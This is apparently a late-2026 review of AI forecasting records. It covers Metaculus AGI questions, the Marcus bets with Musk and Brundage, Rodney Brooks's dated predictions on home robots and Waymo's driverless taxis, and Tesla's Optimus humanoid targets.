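Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the tournament's AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake with FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2030 was a score of 75% on Tiers 1–3, and only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98% on the harder Tier 4. Corrections to the benchmark make exact comparisons difficult, but they cannot explain a difference of more than four years.

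The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon began to look too low before the survey closed. The median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the deadline, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes according to the institute and about four hours according to other accounts. The higher figure is already above both medians.

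The experts also expected an eight-hour horizon by about 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it has recently, it would pass eight hours by autumn 2026.

Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 is correct, AI reached this milestone about four years before the deadline. One such surprise does not refute a 20% forecast, but several in the same direction suggest a bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

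Experts have been too optimistic about some physical tasks. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee, and the median answer was less than six years away. Robots have since folded clothes in demonstrations, but Epoch AI warned in a 2026 review that robots may still fail in ordinary use at tasks that look solved in demonstrations. The researchers' median date gave only a 50% chance of success, so a miss by itself is weak evidence of over-optimism. It does suggest that the bias towards caution in forecasts about mathematics may not extend to robots.

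Most of LEAP's questions about deployment concern 2027 or 2030, so nobody can grade them yet. Panelists who expect slow adoption often cite other people's failed predictions. One cited a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and another recalled Elon Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars. The panel's forecasts of adoption could prove too high even though its forecasts of test scores were too low. Models can pass harder tests within weeks of their release, while ride-hailing companies have to buy cars and get permission city by city.

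Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions is also limited evidence that they will be accurate about 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting near-term current events, and that their skill may not carry over to long-term, radically new events. Geopolitical events often follow past rates, such as how often governments fall in a given year, but there is no past rate for the arrival of AGI.

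In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues compared public participants' answers about AI with their forecasting accuracy in earlier studies. Participants who had been more accurate expected somewhat slower progress on drug discovery and driverless cars, but more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. The correlations were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27, so choosing only the most accurate forecasters would barely have changed the results.

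Superforecasters' long-range forecasts for AI have risen considerably. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. AGI would count as achieved if the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated that it existed. Their 2026 answers to LEAP imply a little over 40% by 2050, about twice as high, though the definition was different and so were some of the forecasters. Experts in the 2022 tournament had already given 45.5% for 2050, but no more than 15 of them answered that question. Among people who answered LEAP in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

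## Metaculus and Gary Marcus: general AI defined by a list of tasks

LEAP's forecast for AGI depends on whether most of its panelists will one day agree that AGI exists. Other forecasters try to avoid arguments over what counts as AGI by listing tasks that a system must do. Two long-running Metaculus questions require one system to do all four tasks on a list. Gary Marcus has offered bets that require AI to do most of the tasks on a list. These lists concern capability, so a system could meet them even if nobody ever sold it.

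### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) appeared on Metaculus in January. A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions to unmask the machine |
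| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one answer per problem |
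| Game or robot | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.

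The system must be unified enough to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or to report its progress while it plays or builds, so a bundle of four specialised programs doesn't qualify. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle a question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The answer is the date when the system and its abilities became public, so it can be backdated.

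Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria, which specify a one-eighth scale Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent model car. The AI may use any suitable robot body but has to work without human help, and one success is enough. Assembling the model is much easier than housework, because the robot has instructions, a known set of parts and a single table to work at. It still has to pick up, align and fasten small pieces, which takes dexterity that skill with text can't replace.

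Even written criteria can change. Manifold's version requires a 90% average on the question set and at least 75% in every subject, but the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires only the average. The easier question first appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. That early wording required that a system had seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

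### How the dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

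In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was April 2030. Over the next eight months, the median moved more than three years further into the future, and over the following year it moved most of the way back. In October 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance of such a system by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

For a long time, Metaculus forecasters put weakly general AI about two years away. Their median forecast was 2028 in October 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, but by March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the median date was only two years away. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) said such forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Forecasters still put the event a little under two years away in July 2025, and a little over two years away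 in July 2026.

### Why the easier question moved later

AI systems scored higher on almost every test between August 2025 and July 2026, yet the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. A median can move later simply because time passes without the event happening. In late August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, the chance by 26 July 2026 was about 36%.

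The question was still open on that day. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would therefore discard the 36% and look for the middle of the remaining 64%:

36% + (64% / 2) = 68%

The original forecast gives a 68% chance by about July 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier, so the forecasters had probably become more optimistic about AI even though their date had moved later.

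The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* may be why no system had qualified. The player has to explore many rooms between rewards, so a system that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. In the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against weak AGI because of this game and the requirement for a unified system. The SAT item is unlikely to be the obstacle, since AI can now solve research-level mathematics problems.

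Some of the tests are also out of date. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so somebody has to decide what would have won its silver award. AI companies have little reason to prepare a flagship model for a discontinued contest or have it spend 100 hours on an Atari game from the 1980s. A capable system may already exist that nobody has tested, or companies may have tried the game and failed, which would be evidence of a technical limit. Public results do not show which explanation for the delay matters more.

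By October 2026, some forecasters apparently thought an existing system might qualify. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast. This is possible because the answer can be backdated, although some forecasters may have left old predictions in place. The median had also moved almost a year earlier since July. That same month, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months of forecasts and found that experts, the public, superforecasters and he himself had mostly expected slower progress, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

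### Marcus's challenge to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

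1. watch a film and accurately explain what is happening, including the characters' conflicts and motives
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert
5. convert arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

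Marcus adapted the list from one that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do them, because three separate programs would not be general.

Marcus's main argument was that AI systems learn well from situations that occur often in their training data but have few examples of unusual ones. He thought a household robot would need much more general intelligence than a driverless car, because homes vary more than roads, which engineers build to similar designs.

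The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised it to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported that a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation had offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. A week after the challenge, Musk had not replied.

He later guessed, even more boldly, that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the stake offered against this guess had grown to $10 million. Epoch AI's office tasks showed that the guess was at least premature.

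### How one robot task can set the date

Marcus's list contains four digital tasks and one for a robot. Suppose that by some date AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each digital task and a 30% chance of being able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that AI can do everything on the list is

0.9⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.20

They are unlikely to be independent, since faster AI research would help with all five. Suppose instead that fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, each digital task has a 98% chance and cooking 50%. With slow progress, the figures are 82% and 10%. The averages are still 90% and 30%, but the chance of all five rises to

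½ × (0.98⁴ × 0.5) + ½ × (0.82⁴ × 0.1) ≈ 0.25

In the extreme case, AI can do either all of the digital tasks or none of them, and the robot can cook only if AI can do the digital tasks. The chance of all five is then 30%. This is the maximum, because the chance of all five can't exceed the chance of the least likely one.

| Criterion | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
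| All four digital tasks | 66% | 69% | 90% |
| All five tasks | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| At least three of the five | 96% | 93% | 90% |

The rule for combining the tasks matters far more here than the correlation between them. The same beliefs about the five tasks give a 20% chance of general AI if a system must do all of them and a 96% chance if three are enough. Correlation makes it more likely that a system will do all five, but also more likely that it will do fewer than three, because several digital tasks can fail together.

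If the tasks are independent, making the digital ones certain would raise the chance of all five only from 20% to 30%. Raising the chance of the robot task to 90% instead would bring it to 59%. Similarly, if AI could do the digital tasks by 2027 and cook by 2033, it would complete the list in 2033, even if it could do the digital tasks sooner.

The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is November 2030, which gives the whole list of tasks an even chance of being completed by then. The model car task must therefore have at least an even chance too, unless forecasters expect the judges to overlook that requirement. This is a fairly optimistic forecast for robot dexterity.

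On another Metaculus question, forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The forecasts may be inconsistent, since adding medians gives only a rough date and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. But both dates could be right if superintelligent software comes before a robot that can build the car, which the definition of general AI requires.

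### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed a bet on a list with no robots at all. His opponent was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain that they left out physical tasks because advances in hardware are unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

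| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately without spoilers; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
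| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that software can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system must now convert 20 out of 20 papers, but the task includes only papers whose proofs rest on results already in formal libraries or reachable with limited extra reading.

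A panel that both men accept will decide the result. They want to know what is technically feasible with modest resources, which they put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges can therefore count a task as feasible even if no company has attempted it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet at these odds, Brundage would need more than a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to expect a profit. But both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and Marcus warns readers not to infer his own beliefs from them.

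Other forecasters were much less confident than Brundage. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. One reason is that he loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks are to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay and scientific discovery, so AI must do at least one of these even if it does the other seven.

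### The ten tasks in December 2026

The judges of the bet had published no ruling by early December 2026. The evidence is strongest for the reading and mathematics tasks. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would accomplish more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements by then, which would be enough for Musk if one system did them. These are forecasts, though, and a single invented fact could break the strict condition on the film and obituary tasks.

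Litt has become more impressed by AI's mathematics. In August 2026 he conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Formalising 20 existing papers without one failure is a different task from writing new mathematics, but his concession makes it look much more achievable.

The expert tasks are in doubt because they require reliability. In 2026 the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina reported that a California lawyer had accepted discipline for fabricated citations in an appeal brief. The case shows that invented citations still reach the courts, but not whether a well-funded system that checked every citation would make the same mistake. The closest evidence on code is that OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with the company's own research tasks, though these differ from writing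 a program for a customer.

AI seems furthest from the prizes for writing. *hurtling through 2026* checks an earlier forecast that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a visual novel (a simple game told mostly through text and pictures) as good as the worst ones on sale. Two AI models judged that this had probably happened, but the forecaster suspected that people had done much more than write a prompt. Even a clear success would be far below the standard needed for a Pulitzer.

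Scientific discovery is probably Brundage's best chance of a prize-level success. If the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up, few people would dispute its importance. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether Claude did the work with "little or no human involvement", given that Levent Alpoge shared the credit. Three years ago a result like this seemed remote, so the 17% estimate from January 2025 is probably out of date. Brundage could still lose on code, legal briefs and video games.

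### What a list can miss

When AGI is defined by a list of tasks, people who predict "AGI by 2029" have to state what would prove them wrong. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on whether a robot has completed a task such as cooking dinner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, accepted Marcus's definition, and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that passing the five tests would be real progress.

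Marcus now argues against relying on fixed tests. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* in reply to a Nature essay that claimed AGI already existed. They argue that developers can often game benchmarks, and that success on a set of known tasks cannot establish general intelligence, which originally meant coping with unfamiliar situations.

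This objection applies more to the Metaculus questions than to Marcus's own lists. Developers can train for a published question set, a particular Atari game or one model car. Marcus's tasks involve an arbitrary kitchen, a new film and almost any new game, so a system has to handle something it has not seen. But his tasks are harder to judge, because honest judges can disagree about whether a book deserves a Pulitzer but not about whether a system explored 24 rooms.

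A list can also set the bar too high. One reader of the Brundage bet pointed out that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so a system that fails at both might still match most people. An AI system could take over most office work and still fail the harder Metaculus question because no robot had built the car. But a system could also pass all four tests without being able to do an office job, because none of the tests requires weeks of work on a loosely defined project.

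Separate forecasts for each task avoid part of this problem. The 99% for novels and 90% for proofs are more informative than one date for the whole list, because they show expected progress in reading and mathematics even if robotics is delayed.

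## Rodney Brooks: dated predictions for robots and driverless cars

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published tables of predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, with separate dates for separate tasks. For some tasks he gives one date for a laboratory demonstration and another for a product, which distinguishes capability from deployment. He has promised to review his predictions every January until 2050. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

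Brooks uses three labels. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year, and "by" a year means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Some events have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date.

### What "no earlier than" commits him to

A "no earlier than" forecast gives an earliest date but no latest date. If Brooks writes "no earlier than 2030", he is wrong only if the event happens before then. Someone who expects the event in 2031 and someone who thinks it impossible could both agree with him. He also gives no probabilities, so nobody can score his forecasts with the rule LEAP uses for its panelists.

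Anyone could build a perfect record of such forecasts by choosing distant dates, so they are informative only when other people expect the event sooner, as many did in 2018. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

A "by" date is riskier than a "no earlier than" date. In July 2026 Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates had passed. He scored the six with "no earlier than" dates as correct. The seventh was that companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic.

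His 2018 post explains how he chose the dates. He assumes a technology is a very long way off if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, even if the physics allows it, and still a long way off if only prototypes exist. It may come fairly soon if companies already use versions of it at scale, the remaining work is evolutionary, and people want it. He admits that even this approach can produce dates that are too early. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, in 1996, and he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the type of traffic.

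### The predictions that bear on 2030

| Event | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter: laboratory demonstration | 2026 | None so far |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Open |
| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Open |
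| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, settled early |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door: laboratory demonstration | 2025 | None so far |
| The same delivery robot in use | 2028 | Correct, settled early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, settled early |
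| A driverless taxi service in one major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | 2032 | "Hemming and hawing": Waymo appears to offer this, but with human help |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that no laboratory had shown a robot that could navigate a cluttered home and handle even a single step. Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner navigate well indoors but cannot handle steps.

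In his July review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks settled his care and delivery forecasts 18 months early, arguing that more than eight of the ten years he had allowed were over with no real visible progress. To prove him wrong about care, a company would have to deploy a robot by the end of 2027 that helps with several tasks. He knew of no robot that could do even one of them repeatedly, so his early verdict seems likely to hold.

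He also wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated the capability. A lack of progress makes a "no earlier than" date safer, so he probably meant that the products may come much later. This suggests that he also treats the dates as rough estimates of when things will happen. Judged that way, several of his robot dates were too early.

In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade that ends on 1 January 2036. One is about quantum computers. The others are:

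- **Driverless cars:** Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether they succeed in the United States, and the human intervention rate will determine whether they are profitable.
- **Humanoid robots:** The dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and walking humanoids will be too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems.
- **Neural networks:** Researchers will develop several alternatives to today's artificial neurons, with no clear winner.
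- **Language models:** Successful products will need models that can explain which data led to an answer, and other software to restrict what they do.

These predictions are harder to judge than the ones from 2018. Brooks thinks robots' dexterity may improve a lot and still be pathetic, so two people could watch the same robot in 2035 and disagree about whether he was right. He bases the prediction on his view that companies are collecting the wrong data for a skill that depends on touch.

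### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Brooks's taxi forecasts are the best test of his method, because a large service now exists. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. It started 2026 in five US metropolitan areas. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October the company counted 15 metropolitan areas (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*).

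Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Bloomberg estimates that more than 2,600 of them are in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, but only dozens are in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, about ten times as many as in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Data from California's regulator show 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, points out that the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. The empty miles matter for Brooks's forecasts because his 2018 post said he was predicting viable businesses,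 not demonstrations.

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. By Waymo's own comparison, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Brooks settled the 50-city forecast in July by arguing that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. His starting point was already out of date, because Tangermann had counted ten metropolitan areas in February in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. Waymo tripled to 15 in 2026 and needs to grow 3.3-fold by the end of 2027 to reach 50 and prove Brooks wrong. Tripling again would bring it to 45.

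Brooks will probably be right, since he knows of no announced Waymo plan for 50 cities, but the margin is much narrower than he suggested. The result could depend on how people count cities. San Francisco and San Jose are both among the 100 biggest cities but belong to one area on Waymo's list, so 45 areas could contain more than 50 of those cities.

### What the remote helpers do

A Waymo car can send a request for advice to a human agent, for example when it comes to a blocked lane. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's cameras and picks another lane or suggests a path. The car's software can then accept or reject the advice.

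Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any one time in February, when the fleet had about 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. They cannot steer the cars, and only a team in the United States can move a stopped one, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

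Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help. Brooks writes that people believe it happens every few miles, but he gives no source. The staffing figures allow a rough check. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, or 3.8 million a week, which is about 325 miles for each hour of an agent's time. If a car requested help every five miles, each agent would receive 65 requests an hour, or one every 55 seconds. Agents could manage that if most requests needed only a quick yes or no, but not if they routinely had to drive the cars remotely.

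A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars can depend on this help. Waymo designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than agents could answer. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo then began updating the software so that cars could act more decisively in a power cut.

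Besides its remote agents, Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks contrasts this with an ordinary taxi, whose driver deals with such problems.

### Whether the taxis count as driverless

The answer depends on whether a "driverless" car may ask a person for help:

| Forecast | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
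|---|---|---|
| Ten major cities, no earlier than 2025 | Correct; it has not happened | Correct; it happened in 2026 |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, no earlier than 2028 | Correct so far | Correct so far |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in one city's service area, no earlier than 2032 | Correct so far | Wrong by about eight years, unless limits on where the cars stop disqualify the service |

(The ten-city forecast also required that people drive the same cars at other times, a condition that the table ignores.)

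In July Brooks relaxed his criterion for the 50-city forecast, so that services with remote helpers now count if nobody sits in a front seat. The change made no difference to that forecast, but it would have counted against his forecast for 2032, where he did not apply it. In January 2025 he had conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he refused to count it because people were involved.

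The 2018 post gives critics more reason to think Brooks reads his criteria in his own favour. It doesn't mention remote helpers. It contrasts cars that have staff in the front seats with the empty cars Waymo had just begun to test in Phoenix, which seem to be driverless in the ordinary sense. Brooks also refuses to count small four-legged robots as home robots, partly because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful, though his prediction only required a robot that could get around a home. He also has a commercial interest, because his company Robust.AI sells warehouse robots and he advertises that they need no remote operators.

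Brooks answers that the industry changed its promise. In 2018, he says, everyone understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no human control once it had a destination. Companies then delivered cars that seem self-driving to passengers but rely on people the companies rarely mention. Since January 2025 he has labeled such cases separately, as "hemming and hawing". He had also predicted in 2018 that people would claim early successes that had not really happened.

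This answer is more convincing about capability than about deployment. The power cut showed that Waymo's cars could not yet handle a foreseeable problem on their own at that scale. Senator Markey's office (2026) says that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the companies' claim that their software ignores dangerous advice. But the newsletter Changing Lanes compares the remote agents to air traffic controllers, who guide planes but don't fly them.

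The relevant measure for deployment is how much labour the company saves. Brooks has called the intervention rate the key metric because it determines profit, and having one agent for 43 cars removes most of the cost of drivers. Understanding AI, quoted by Human Progress, called 70 agents a surprisingly small number with big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. By this standard the San Francisco service is driverless, and Brooks's forecast for 2032 holds only if "anywhere" is read strictly. Waymo chooses where to pick Brooks up and rarely drops him at his house.

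### The four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, explained why he thinks other people's dates are so often too early. He distinguishes four processes that run at different speeds:

| Process | How long it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10–20 years from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | The first model of an artificial neuron dates from 1943; deep networks overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012 |
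| Hype | As little as a year | In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco advertised AI agents; a year later nearly every bus with AI adverts did |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for machines | A car drove itself on a German motorway in 1987; driverless fleets are still tiny |
| Economic change | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

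Brooks thinks people see new results every few months and expect deployment or economic change at the same speed. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls helping to invent a way for robots to map their surroundings in 1985, which took about thirty years to become practical. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument that new technologies spread slowly.

The Falcon 9 rocket is a counterexample, and Brooks concedes that its growth surprised him. SpaceX launched it 46 times in its first eight years and 536 times in the next eight, for a total of 582. By then it was launching more than three a week. Brooks calls this growth of 38% a year, which is the growth rate of the running total, not of the number of launches each year.

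Brooks gave part of the explanation in his 2018 post, where he called reusable rockets "easy" because engineers had decades of experience with nearly every component. SpaceX was also its own customer for about half of the launches, which carried satellites for its internet service, Starlink, so it didn't have to wait for other companies to change how they worked. AI companies that use their own models for research are in a similar position, so automated research could spread through them in much less than twenty years. Waymo is only partly in that position, because it owns its cars and runs the service but still has to win over cities and passengers.

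A reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years. Brooks replied that people always believe their time is different. This belief may explain why forecasters are biased, but it is not evidence about how fast AI is spreading. Revenue from the most advanced AI reached about $100 billion a year less than four years after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with a twenty-year wait for software. However, companies can buy a tool long before they reorganise their work around it, and Brooks expects the reorganisation to be slow. His figure of fifty years for economic change can't be tested by 2030.

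### What he foresaw about language models

Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw large language models coming. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said researchers had already published papers on it. Language models became the centre of attention in 2023, and the key paper behind them had appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the invention would be. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

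Language models are a form of deep learning, so the forecast is correct only if "beyond deep learning" means a new focus of excitement rather than a new technique. Brooks gave that interpretation in 2018, when he told a reader that he expected the methods to remain useful while the hype moved on to something else.

In the same post, Brooks predicted that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", with separate systems for separate jobs. This now looks wrong for software, since a single model can write programs, solve research-level mathematics problems and hold a conversation. The prediction has held up much better for robots.

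## Humanoid robots: company targets, bank forecasts and roboticists' doubts

Brooks expects nobody to sell dexterous robot hands widely before 2030, but several companies have told investors and customers to expect useful humanoid robots sooner. A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Homes and factories already suit human bodies, so a robot that handled objects as people do could take over manual jobs without changes to the workplace. Brooks points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the companies making humanoids accept that this plan requires hands close to human ability.

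### Tesla's targets

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has set the most ambitious targets, all for the company's humanoid, Optimus. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 that year, but a year later he spoke of only several hundred, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. On an earnings call in October 2025, he promised a production-ready prototype of the third version by March 2026. He said it would be so lifelike that people would have to poke it to believe it was a robot, according to Halk TV's *Musk robot ordusu hazırlıyor*. In November 2025 he announced a production line in Fremont, California, for a million robots a year and another in Texas for ten million, as Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus’ pilot line will already have an incredible annual output* reports.

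| Date of target | Target | Result by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | Prototype of version 3 on show by March 2026 | Missed; Tesla had not shown its latest version |
| January 2026 | First commercial deliveries by 2027 | Open; Musk now expects them in late 2027 |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Open |

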